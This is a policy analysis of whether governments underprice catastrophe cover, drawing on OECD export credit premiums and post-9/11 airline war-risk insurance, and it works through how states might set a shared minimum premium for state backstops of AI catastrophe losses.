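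The estimate could be much too low or much too high. China Eximbank puts confidentiality clauses in its loans to governments, so EXIM may miss some deals, while the correction for overlap could be too small. Even agencies that cooperate can report wrong figures. Germany's correction of its 2024 data lowered EXIM's world total for that year from $191.1 billion to $184.3 billion.

By EXIM's figures, Chinese export credit peaked at about $39 billion in 2018 and has since fallen by roughly 40%. China's investment support also fell, which is the main reason investment support declined worldwide. Part of China's decline in investment support may only reflect missing data, since EXIM can count only the activity it can track and describes these data as increasingly opaque.

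China's lenders had their own reasons to pull back. After a growing number of projects failed, the Chinese banking regulator imposed stricter risk controls on state lenders in 2017. Losses can therefore restrain a government that hasn't signed an agreement, but only after it has made the bad loans.

Some of the activity also moved to other institutions. In a limited set of strategic sectors that EXIM examined, the number of foreign deals by Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled from 2018 to 2019 and then stayed at around 50 a year. The companies financed these deals with their own money or loans from state banks. An American exporter may therefore face as much Chinese state support as before, even when its competitor has no Chinese export credit.

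### The talks with China

Governments have tried to write rules that would also bind China. In February 2012 President Obama and Xi Jinping, then China's vice-president, started the International Working Group on export credits, with the long-term aim of a new set of international rules.

On 19 November 2020 the European Union and ten like-minded countries suspended the technical negotiations. According to the Council of the European Union, the members could not agree on disclosing the terms of their export finance or on committing to international standards for sustainable debt. At the end of each year, the EU considers whether to call a high-level meeting. In 2025 it decided that the conditions had not been met and that a meeting would not be in its interests.

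The disagreement over disclosure was probably the more serious obstacle to a common minimum premium. Countries can agree on a minimum before they settle debt standards, but they can't check whether others are charging it if premiums are secret. China also had less to gain from disclosure than the Participants did, because secrecy makes its offers harder to match.

The Participants began the first phase of modernising their own rules in the same month that the talks stopped without bringing China under stricter ones. That phase ended in July 2023 and made the rules more flexible, allowing longer loans and lowering the minimum premium for many of them.

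### What governments and business want next

The European Union has proposed a second phase to allow more flexibility in competing with countries outside the OECD, especially in developing markets, and to increase transparency about official support that the Arrangement does not cover. The Council also complains that Participants themselves increasingly use untied products to promote their national interests. In December 2025 the member states' heads of delegation agreed to set out the EU's ambitions and pursue them with the other Participants.

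Part of the flexibility would come from new rules on tied aid. The present rules ban it for richer developing countries and for commercially viable projects, and they normally require a subsidy of at least 35%, equivalent to $35 million on a $100 million loan. That minimum makes aid too expensive to use casually as a sales tool. Lowering it would help exporters compete with cheap Chinese loans, but would also make it cheaper for Participants to outbid each other.

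The Business at OECD and European Banking Federation's *Statement on the Future of the OECD Arrangement* (2026) warns that the Arrangement could lose relevance without further reform. It calls for wider membership, more disclosure, and rules that cover the full range of modern support. Business at OECD's own paper calls more specifically for lower premiums for green and social projects, repayment terms of up to 22 years for all such projects, more support for costs in the buyer's country, and rules suited to software and services.

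Software would be hard to fit into the premium formula. The formula requires a loan of known size and a repayment schedule, from which an agency can work out the horizon of risk. A customer that pays for a cloud service by usage has neither. The Participants would have to invent a substitute, such as a minimum annual payment from the customer.

Business at OECD also wants agencies to be able to support up to 95% of the export contract, instead of the normal 85%. A temporary common line had allowed 95%, but TXF's *OECD ends Common Line on 95% cover* (December 2024) reported that it would not be renewed.

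For a $100 million contract, the change would raise the loan from $85 million to $95 million and cut the buyer's own payment from $15 million to $5 million. In the worked deal, the premium would rise from $7.42 million to $8.29 million, but the rate would stay at 8.73% of the loan because the formula does not include the buyer's cash payment. A buyer with less of its own money in a project has less to lose if the project fails, so the state would take on more risk per dollar of loan at the same price.

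More disclosure would not have that drawback, but governments may find it hard to agree on. In November 2025, only five of the eleven Participants signed a joint statement on voluntarily disclosing their energy deals. Energy is unusually contentious, though, because disclosing those deals is part of a dispute over fossil fuels.

The argument for looser terms also depends on whom exporters compete with. In 2025, credits under the Arrangement were about four times EXIM's estimate for China. A lower minimum premium might help in tenders with a Chinese bidder, but it would also apply in tenders where a Participant backs every bidder, and there it would only transfer money to the buyer. Matching limits the cheaper terms to cases where a non-Participant has made a low offer, though an agency must obtain proof of that offer in time.

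## Do states underprice catastrophe cover for their own industries?

A price floor for AI backstops would achieve little if governments charged enough without one. Export credit agencies undercut each other when covering loans to foreign buyers, but an AI backstop would cover rare disasters caused by a country's own companies. Airline insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a closer precedent, because within weeks many governments began insuring competing airlines against the same catastrophe.

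### Why airlines needed state insurance

Before the September 11 attacks, an airline's ordinary policy covered what it would owe to people on the ground if terrorists crashed one of its planes. A large airline typically had well over $1 billion of this third-party cover, according to the European Commission's 2002 review of the insurance crisis, *Mededeling van de Commissie inzake verzekeringen in de luchtvervoersector*. After the attacks, nearly all insurers used their right to cancel it at seven days' notice, which left most airlines with $50 million of cover.

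Aircraft leases and loans usually require war-risk insurance, and so do some countries that airlines fly to. Without state help, many airlines would have had to stop flying.

### American cover was cheap and lasted 13 years

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sold the American cover. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that it charged $7.50 per take-off for $100 million of cover, and that the government also bore losses above that amount. A private group led by the insurer AIG wanted $1.85 per passenger for $950 million of cover on top of the first $50 million. For a plane with 100 passengers, the private price was $185, compared with the FAA's $7.50.

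Yearly totals are a better guide because the two products differed. FlightGlobal later put the FAA's charges for all US airlines at $150 million a year and private quotes at $500 million. The airlines therefore paid less than a third of the private price for more dependable cover, since the FAA, unlike private insurers, could not cancel at seven days' notice.

Two stock analysts cited by FlightGlobal estimated a much higher cost of $1.33 per passenger at the nine largest airlines, most of it FAA charges. That would have been roughly $780 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the $163 million the programme collected in the 2013 financial year, when it covered almost every US airline against more kinds of loss.

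When Congress extended the cover to passengers and the aircraft themselves in November 2002, it kept the price down by capping each airline's total premium at twice what the airline had paid for third-party cover alone that June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance*, a 2014 briefing for Congress, the programme paid all of a loss from the first dollar, up to a limit that varied by airline. The law required the FAA to base premiums on risk "to the extent practical", but the cap held most of them down.

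The FAA itself considered the premiums too low for the risk. By July 2014 its insurance fund held about $2.2 billion, while the 2001 attacks had caused around $5.6 billion in aviation losses at 2014 prices. Yet the programme had paid only about $10 million in claims since 2001, most of it for a plane that an airline employee stole and crashed into a terminal building. At $163 million a year, premiums would pay for a $5.6 billion disaster every 34 years. The FAA may have charged enough if such attacks are rarer than that, but 13 years without one is too short a period to tell.

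Airlines' later choices also cast some doubt on the FAA's view. Between April and August 2014, 17 of the 44 insured airlines cancelled their FAA policies and bought private ones, and the share of American passenger traffic that the programme covered fell from 99% to 4%. These airlines preferred private insurers' prices to the federal premiums that were supposedly too low. The private policies may have covered less, since the FAA also insured against nuclear attack and war between great powers. Still, the subsidy had clearly shrunk since 2002, although the formula for the maximum premium had not changed.

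The programme proved hard to end. The president's budgets for 2012 and 2013 proposed that airlines bear the first $150 million of losses, and the 2014 budget would have moved 20% of the market to private insurers each year. The airlines' trade association replied that ending the programme would undermine the industry's economic viability. Congress kept extending it, and the FAA's *Aviation insurance* gives its expiry date as 11 December 2014.

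### European cover had a minimum price and an end date

European governments also gave airlines free cover at first. Luxembourg promised its two airlines one month of free cover, up to $2 billion per event. Britain initially charged its airlines nothing but charged airports and ground service companies from the start, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2001).

EU finance ministers decided on 22 September 2001 that governments could provide cover only where private cover had failed. Governments had to charge a reasonable premium that reflected the risk as far as possible, though they could waive it briefly. The European Commission's *The repercussions of the terrorist attacks in the United States* (2001) added that a scheme must treat all of a country's airlines alike and must not leave them better off than before the attacks. Governments that continued beyond the first month had to follow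 common guidelines on how much cover to provide and how to set premiums.

The Commission could enforce these conditions because free or cheap cover was state aid, which it had the power to forbid. The European Commission's *Aide d’Etat nº NN 140/2001* (2001) approved Luxembourg's free guarantee. The airlines were still paying their private insurers at least as much as before, and Luxembourg had ended the scheme after a month. Britain began to charge its airlines under guidelines the Commission issued on 23 October.

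A working group of EU governments and the Commission then reviewed the terms every month. Its members had agreed on principles for the level of cover and the premium, on the understanding that airlines would pay a market price. In July 2002, when private insurers were charging roughly $1.25 to $1.85 per passenger, the Commission recommended that states charge the same premium as the cheapest private offer.

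For about a year, the EU had something close to a price floor for catastrophe cover. Like the OECD rule for borrowers in rich countries, the EU rule based its price on the private market, using quotes from the few insurers that still offered the cover. Governments would have no such quotes for losses beyond what any private insurer will cover.

The Commission first set an end date of 31 December 2001, then postponed it to 31 October 2002. Insurance Journal's *European Airlines, Airports Warn of Risks If Govt. Coverage Is Ended* (2002) reported that the Commission refused a further extension because it judged that private cover was available again. Britain ended its state cover on 31 October. Dombey (2002) reported in the Financial Times that several other governments intended to continue without approval, so even an authority with legal powers could not count on every government obeying the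 deadline.

### Did cheap American cover hurt European airlines?

European airlines complained that they would be at a cost disadvantage if they had to buy private insurance while other countries kept their schemes. The Association of European Airlines called the end of state guarantees "an alarming prospect", according to European Sources Online's *European airlines suffer terrorism insurance blow* (2002). Airports had a stronger complaint about the amount of cover available. FlightGlobal reported that an airport could buy $1 billion of third-party cover before the attacks, but only $50 million to $150 million in 2002.

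The Commission found that some non-European governments charged their airlines considerably less for cover than European governments did, and that others charged nothing. But it considered the effect on competition limited, especially on intercontinental routes, where tickets cost more.

The arithmetic supports the Commission. Even if one airline paid $1.85 per passenger and its rival paid nothing, the difference would be less than 0.5% of a $400 transatlantic fare. It would be 3% of a $60 short-haul fare, but American and European airlines seldom competed on such routes.

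Governments outside Europe therefore sold catastrophe cover below the market price, but the evidence that governments were competing to undercut each other is weak. Most were trying to keep airlines flying, and some EU governments raised their charges while the American scheme stayed cheap. The European Commission may have had a lot to do with that restraint. In 2001 it said it could not address distortions caused by direct American aid to airlines without an agreement with the United States, and promised to propose a code of conduct.

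### Why the international pool never started

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, planned to replace the national schemes with a common fund, later called Globaltime. Airlines everywhere would pay in $0.50 per passenger, and the fund would cover third-party losses between $50 million and $1.5 billion. Until it had enough money, governments would guarantee it in proportion to their contributions to ICAO's budget.

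European airlines proposed a regional version, Eurotime, at the same price. Participating governments would have received 20% of the premiums, or $0.10 per passenger, in return for their guarantee. The Commission valued that guarantee at about $0.80 per passenger, the amount airlines would save compared with private insurance. With 650 million passengers a year, governments would have collected $65 million annually for a guarantee worth about $520 million to the airlines.

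That gap does not prove that $65 million was too little to cover governments' expected losses. In its first year the fund could have paid only $150 million of a $1 billion claim, leaving governments to pay the other $850 million. At $65 million a year, the fee would cover one $850 million payment about every 13 years. But airlines would still have received a large benefit, so joint action by governments does not guarantee a market price.

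The global plan could start only if countries providing 51% of ICAO's budget joined. The United States contributed about 30% and Japan about 15%, so without them nearly every other country would have had to join. The EU countries, which contributed 32%, did not want to carry the burden unless the United States or Japan also joined.

By October 2002 support for the plan had reached 38%, though many supporters attached conditions, according to FlightGlobal. Support later stalled at 43%, FlightGlobal reported, although hopes rose that Japan might join, which would have been enough for the plan to go ahead. ICAO extended the deadline for replies to May 2003 and set up a group to examine the conditions. The plan eventually went on standby in case private cover disappeared again, according to Insurance Post's *Lack of votes keeps scheme grounded*.

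The American position probably mattered most. US airlines already had cheap cover that their insurer could not suddenly cancel, so their government had little reason to share other countries' risks. Private cover was also returning, which made the plan less urgent for everyone else. A country that already gives its AI developers cheap cover might likewise see little benefit in an international scheme.

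### AI cover in December 2026

An insurance policy can explicitly cover AI losses, exclude them or not mention them. If it doesn't mention them, the insurer and its customer may dispute whether it covers them after a loss. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies. Some insurers also sell AI cover. Munich Re, for example, insures businesses against AI models that perform worse than promised.

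Such products deal with ordinary losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) judges AI threats by insurers' long-standing tests, such as whether a loss is accidental, whether it has an upper limit, whether anyone can estimate it, and whether a customer would pay the necessary premium. Losses from a chatbot's bad advice to a customer can pass these tests. A catastrophe that spreads through many companies' systems at once would probably fail at least the second and third.

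No government is known to sell cover for AI catastrophes, and the detailed proposals for it come from researchers. The forecast that governments would undercut each other on price is therefore based on other industries. Governments may already provide implicit backstops, because they could hardly refuse all help after a disaster.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes an explicit backstop modelled on American nuclear insurance. After a reactor accident, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and the nuclear industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion. The paper says the government pays the rest, but the law limits the industry's liability and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims beyond that limit.

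The paper argues that a similar structure would prevent a sudden withdrawal of AI cover like the one airlines suffered, and that a government could demand security measures or premiums in return. It also notes that the nuclear scheme has made the government a little money. This is weak evidence that the cover is priced adequately, because the United States has had no nuclear accident large enough to reach the government's layer.

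Several American proposals would change what developers owe, and so how much there is to insure:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is probably the bill in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
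- The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the legal hurdles for third parties that want to sue an AI developer, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation.
- Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

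Wider liability would increase the pressure for a backstop, because a company that could owe hundreds of billions of dollars has good reason to ask its government to limit its liability. Without any liability, however, a company would have no reason to buy insurance.

### Trout's compulsory insurance programme

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan for pricing a backstop. It starts from the fact that a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer with $50 billion causes a $500 billion disaster, it loses $50 billion, and the victims or the state bear the other $450 billion. The developer therefore has too little reason to prevent disasters that would cost more than it can pay.

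The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested that courts impose punitive damages for smaller harms that signal a risk of larger ones. Trout objects that this might be unconstitutional, that such harms may be hard to find, and that juries would be inconsistent in estimating how the smaller harms relate to the larger risk. Developers might also decide that spending money on lawyers protects them better than spending it on safety.

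Trout would instead make developers buy insurance from the state before training any model above a certain size, measured by computing power and adjusted for more efficient algorithms. They would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. If the agency estimated the damage at $500 billion and the experts estimated the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss would be $500 million.

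Developers want low fees, so Trout relies on a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn money for an answer that is more common than the group predicted. Suppose they expect 20% to choose "one in a thousand" and 30% do. The score is the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.41. If they had expected 40%, it would be about −0.29. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to be honest do best by being honest too.

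The reward for an honest answer has to exceed what the developer could save on its fee by giving a false one. If a false answer could cut a $500 million fee by 10%, the reward would have to be more than $50 million. Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. That removes the incentive to understate its own risk, but Trout notes that a developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger to raise its competitors' fees. Trout would therefore fill most of the group with independent experts, fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

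The survey could give the wrong price even if every expert answered honestly, because the method rewards them for reporting what they believe, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. If they put the probability at 1% when it is really 0.1%, the fee is ten times too high. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. If a disaster destroyed the state as well, no insurer would be left to pay, so the fee would serve only as a tax on risk.

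The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. The standard formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $16 million, of which the state pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the state adds nothing.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) agrees with Trout that a well-designed backstop could act like a tax on dangers that private insurers cannot cover, but warns that a badly designed one would encourage recklessness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* keeps private insurers in the first layer, while Trout's plan has the state insure developers directly so that the fee can influence their behaviour. The two plans overlap, however, since Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*,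 also wants compulsory private insurance, with the state handling only what private insurers cannot.

Trout designs the programme for a single country. A developer might avoid a fee on each training run by training abroad, where a government could charge less or nothing. The forecast of a price race is most plausible here.

A developer also has less reason to pay for a backstop than a foreign buyer has to pay for an export guarantee. The guarantee lowers the interest on the buyer's loan, while an AI backstop, by definition, pays losses that the developer could not have paid. The direct benefit goes to the victims, so the developer may see the full fee as a pure cost. The developer gains indirectly if customers or regulators insist on the cover, as aircraft lessors did. Otherwise, a government that wants the full fee has to make the cover compulsory, which gives the developer a reason to look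 for a cheaper country.

That reason is stronger when the fee is larger. Airline premiums were too small to matter much. A $5 million fee on a $1 billion training run would probably not affect where a developer trained the model, but a $500 million fee would matter a great deal.

### How a government could undercharge

A government can subsidise AI cover without advertising a low price. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $20 billion and a 0.1% chance of one that costs $500 billion. Developers and private insurers can pay the first $50 billion, and the state pays the rest. The state would then pay an average of $450 million a year (0.1% of $450 billion). Leaving out running costs, any fee below that would underprice the cover.

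| Form of underpricing | Fee per year | State's expected payments per year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low fee:** the state charges a third of the cost | $150 million | $450 million | $300 million |
| **Liability cap without a fee:** developers owe at most $20 billion, and the state pays the rest | None | $480 million | $480 million |
| **Low threshold:** the state pays everything above $10 billion, but the fee stays the same | $450 million | $590 million | $140 million |
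| **Unstated rescue:** no law requires the state to pay, but there is an 80% chance that it would | None | $360 million | $360 million |

The American airline programme charged a low fee and covered losses from the first dollar. The US programme for other terrorism losses charges insurers nothing in advance, although the government can recover money later through a charge on commercial policies. Nuclear operators have a liability cap. If a government caps liability and does not pay for losses above the cap, the victims bear them, and the developer benefits as much as if the government had paid.

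Some of these subsidies are also easier for another government to detect than others. Fees are published, and liability caps appear in statutes. The threshold is harder to judge, because an outsider has to know what private insurers could have covered. An expectation of rescue is the hardest to detect, because the government may sincerely deny it until the disaster happens. An agreement that fixed only the minimum fee would cover the first row of the table and leave governments free to compete through the other three.

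## Designing a minimum premium for AI backstops, step by step

States could agree on a minimum price for AI cover before any of them has a cheap programme that it wants to keep. They would have to repeat the Participants' work on export credits, but for a much less familiar risk.

### Defining the cover

An export credit agency knows what it has promised to pay because the loan has a fixed principal and repayment schedule, and the borrower defaults when it misses a payment. For an AI backstop, states would first have to agree on which events it covers, how large a loss must be before the state pays, the upper limit of the state's share, and who certifies that a covered event has happened.

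CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress decide most of this in advance if it creates an American backstop. The paper cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether an "act of war" exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the two sides settled only in January 2024.

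States would also need the same trigger for payment. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) compares three triggers for catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high yield but lose their money if a specified disaster happens:

- **A court award** is accurate but slow.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows fast payment, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe.
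- **Total losses across the industry** avoid arguments over which developer was at fault, but each developer then bears less of the cost of its own carelessness.

If one state paid after a court award and another paid as soon as losses passed a threshold, they would be selling different products. Their developers would not be on equal terms even if both states charged the same minimum premium.

The cover also needs an upper limit. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, found that expected damage in its model was infinite unless the largest possible accident was capped. AI losses may not follow the same pattern, but if they did, no finite premium would be enough for unlimited cover. A limit makes it possible to calculate a premium, though the government might still compensate victims for losses above the limit without having charged for that risk.

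The calculations below use an illustrative example in which a state covers one developer's losses between $50 billion and $150 billion, and any disaster that reaches this $100 billion layer uses up all of it.

The lower limit is hard to set because a backstop should start where private money runs out. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) that the developer Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. On paper, that would have covered nearly the whole loss, but Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion in spending, and lenders might refuse further credit after a disaster. States would have to review the limit often.

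### Rating the developer

When the Participants' experts classify Kenya, they are judging a foreign country, and a milder category lowers the minimum premium for every Participant. With AI cover, each state would be rating its own companies. A lenient rating of an American developer would help only that developer, so the United States would have a reason to be lenient, and other states would have a reason to suspect that it was.

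The home government may also have the best evidence of a model's risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. A government would probably be less willing to share those scores with a rival state.

States could copy the aircraft agreement, in which members share one list of ratings and an outside agency can settle disputes. The outside agency would be the difficult part to copy. AI Frontiers proposes an independent index of each developer's safety practices, which could draw on the work of testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. But no such index has a record of predicting disasters, whereas credit rating agencies can check their ratings against decades of defaults.

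Weil (2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*) objects that developers who choose their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest, and would instead require liability insurance so that whoever judges the risk has money at stake. A government that rates its own national champion has a similar conflict. Private insurers would help if they covered the first losses, since they would lose everything they had put up in any disaster that reached the state's layer. But because their losses would be capped, they would have less reason to care whether the final bill was $60 billion or $150 billion.

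Rating errors would also be much larger than they are for export credits. Moving up one country category raises a government's minimum premium on a ten-year horizon by 25% to 88%, while two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten on the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Setting the rate

The OECD's actuarial premium for borrowers in rich countries is the expected loss plus 20% for other costs. The same method gives these yearly premiums for the $100 billion layer:

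| Chance of losing the whole layer in a year | Expected loss | Premium | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10,000** | $10 million | $12 million | 0.02% |
| **1 in 1,000** | $100 million | $120 million | 0.18% |
| **1 in 100** | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | 1.8% |

The last column uses Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is $68 billion at a yearly rate.

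Private investors would charge more than the state's $120 million for this layer. According to AI Frontiers, buyers of catastrophe bonds have typically received the expected loss plus two to five times that amount, which would be $300 million to $600 million at odds of 1 in 1,000. Private investors also could not cover the whole layer. AI Frontiers estimates that the first AI catastrophe bonds might raise $350 million to $500 million, which is at most half a percent of it. States therefore could not simply adopt a market price, as the Participants did for rich countries.

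The states could bargain over a figure instead, as the Participants did for country categories 1 to 7. An arbitrary figure can stop states from undercutting each other and still be too low. If they settled on $120 million when the true odds were 1 in 100, each state would collect a tenth of the proper premium, and developers would still be taking risks largely at public expense.

Governments might also hesitate to agree on a premium of $120 million for $100 billion of cover, because they would in effect be telling their citizens that the chance of a catastrophe at that company was 1 in 1,000 every year.

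### Would the price change anyone's decision?

If Anthropic passed the $120 million premium on to its customers in proportion to what they pay, a $20 monthly subscription would cost about 4 cents more. The $1.2 billion premium would add only 35 cents. Nolan reports that new model pricing and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is twice the quarterly cost of the $1.2 billion premium.

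An export premium has more influence than an AI premium would because it affects a single tender. The government in the worked deal pays $8.73 million on a $100 million loan and can compare that charge directly with a rival offer before choosing a turbine. An AI premium would be one of a developer's many running costs, spread over everything it sells.

The largest premium would still be a heavy burden. It would have added $300 million to Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, an increase of more than half. It would also take 60% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $2 billion a year, and companies of that size might move abroad to avoid it. At odds of 1 in 1,000 or less, however, access to chips, electricity and staff would probably matter far more to a large developer than the premium.

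Waiving $120 million would also have little effect on the budget of any state that could credibly promise $100 billion. A government might therefore undercharge because of lobbying at home, even if no other state had cut its price.

The premium could matter more through how it varies with risk. A developer that cut its odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would save $60 million a year, if the rater noticed. According to AI Frontiers, leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so a saving of that size could pay for useful work. Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. If every state charged the same flat minimum, developers would get no such reward.

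### Equalising the other terms

As the Participants do for export cover, states would have to adjust the minimum for differences in the product:

- **Victims abroad.** If half of the expected losses fall in other countries and the policy excludes them, the $120 million premium should fall to $60 million.
- **Repayment after a disaster.** A state that can recover a third of its payments from the industry should charge $80 million. This assumes that the industry is still able to pay.
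- **Contracts with customers.** Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit. OpenAI's standard business terms, by contrast, cap its liability at 12 months of a customer's fees, according to CSIS. The same backstop could therefore be worth more to one developer than to the other.
- **Liability law.** A state can reduce what developers owe without changing the premium.

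Changes in liability law would cause the most argument, because governments can have good reasons for them. In November 2026, officials from the White House's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose more, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). More disclosure could make AI safer, but lower liability could also be a subsidy, and other countries would have trouble telling how much of a change was a safety measure and how much was a subsidy.

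A government could also get around the floor by charging the full premium and giving it back in another form. A ban on offsetting the premium with cheap official finance, like the one for export credits, would not be enough to prevent this, because AI developers receive many other kinds of public help, such as tax breaks, cheap electricity and public contracts. A tax break worth 0.1% of Anthropic's $895 billion in planned spending would return about $895 million, enough to pay the $120 million annual premium for more than seven years.

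### Giving notice and matching

Notice of a reduced export premium gives rivals time to respond before the buyer chooses. AI cover would have no single moment of choice, because a state might renew the policy every year for decades and developers would choose where to build over several years. States could give notice at each renewal and each change in the law, and the notice would have to include the trigger, the limits and the assumed odds of a payout as well as the price.

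Matching would also work differently. If one state waived its premium and a second did the same in response, the second would remove one reason for its developers to leave, but it would not win a specific export order. Both states' cover would then be free. The threat of matching could still deter the first state from waiving its premium, but only if that state wanted to attract developers and was not merely giving in to its own industry.

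The agreement would not constrain a state that offered no explicit backstop and charged no premium, because an implied guarantee has no price to compare with the minimum. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a government cannot credibly rule out a rescue in advance.

A floor on explicit cover could even make this worse. The Arrangement does not require governments to offer export guarantees. If an AI agreement did the same, a government that disliked the minimum premium could close its programme and let developers rely on an eventual rescue. To prevent this, states would have to promise to charge every large developer, whether or not they offered it cover. That charge would be closer to a minimum tax than to a minimum insurance price, and legislatures would probably resist it more.

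### Checking the rate against losses

The Participants can compare premiums with claims, although the results take years to become informative. The same comparison would be far less useful for AI backstops. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them has one in ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. A decade without a catastrophe would be the most likely result even if the right premium were $1.2 billion for each developer.

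To rule out a 1% annual chance of a loss per developer with 95% confidence, governments would need about 298 developer-years without a loss, or about 60 years with five developers. If the chance were 1%, a loss-free run that long would happen only about 5% of the time. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 1,000 would take nearly 3,000 developer-years.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that disasters are independent and that the odds stay the same. If all five developers shared a weakness and always failed together, ten years would supply ten observations instead of fifty, and a decade without a disaster would be 90% likely at annual odds of 1%. The technology would also change over the decade. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of the coding tasks AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, so a record from 2026 would be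 weak evidence about the systems of 2036.

Suppose officials begin by thinking that odds of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely. Averaging the two premiums gives $660 million. With five independent developers, the evidence from the next ten years should change their view as follows:

| After ten years | Weight on odds of 1 in 100 | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| **No catastrophe** | 39% | $540 million |
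| **At least one catastrophe** | 89% | $1.08 billion |

A perfect record would thus justify a cut of less than a fifth. The industry would no doubt ask for more.

Nuclear insurance is a more encouraging example of pricing risk without a record of losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurers once estimated the frequency of serious reactor incidents at roughly 1 in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated 1 in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. People with their own money at risk can therefore make useful estimates from limited data. But officials would set the price in an AI agreement, and the official nuclear estimate was one-fiftieth of the insurers'. The same gap would reduce a $120 million premium to $2.4 million.

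Near misses could help, because they happen more often than catastrophes. Trout would make developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", which include events that could easily have caused a catastrophe. CSIS wants a confidential American database of AI incidents, modelled on the system that gives pilots limited protection from enforcement when they report dangerous mistakes. It also wants compulsory reporting of severe incidents. Illinois already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

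Governments would then need a way to infer the chance of a $100 billion disaster from a list of smaller failures. To set a shared minimum, they would also have to show each other the embarrassing failures.

### Bringing in the main states

The five leading developers that AI Frontiers counts (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) all belong to American companies, so a floor without the United States would leave out most of the market. If China did not join, American developers would be exposed to their main foreign competitors, and the long negotiations over export credits never brought China under a common minimum.

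China already treats insurance as industrial policy. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines that, according to CSIS, name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves. The state-controlled insurer PICC has begun to cover claims over AI-generated content, such as copyright infringement. These are ordinary losses, and the guidelines do not show that China plans to undercharge for catastrophes. But a government could hide a subsidy in a reserve fund while its state-controlled insurer published a premium that looked adequate. An agreement would have to specify when such an insurer's price counts as the government's price.

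States could start more modestly by adopting a disclosure rule for AI cover before they agree on any price. Under Article 4 of the OECD text, a Participant must answer a non-Participant's questions about the terms it is offering in a competitive deal, as long as the non-Participant does the same. A similar rule would not help with a guarantee that a government denies having given.

Governments that have long worked with a price floor are not pressing for stricter rules. *Heads of G7 Export Credit Agencies* (2026), the communiqué of an April meeting in Washington, stresses the agencies' role in national industrial strategies and supports more flexible financing. It also mentions AI as an area for closer cooperation, but doesn't say what that would involve. Given these priorities, the agencies seem more likely to finance AI exports than to propose a charge on AI developers.

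### The best case for a floor

Very few governments would have to agree on a minimum premium for AI backstops. The aircraft rules show that a few producing states can maintain detailed common prices, even when each backs a national champion. There would also be only a few developers to rate, so experts could study each one closely, which would be impossible for the thousands of companies that buy machinery on credit.

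Foreign governments would also have a stronger reason to insist on a proper price for AI cover than they do for export credits. If a state undercharges for an export guarantee, its own taxpayers bear the losses and the foreign buyer gains, whereas undercharging for AI cover gives the developer less reason to prevent a disaster that could harm people in any country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws on nuclear accidents to argue that once claims exceed private capacity, only governments, acting alone or together, can reliably ensure full compensation. Countries that might have to help pay that compensation have good grounds to ask what the developer's home government is charging.

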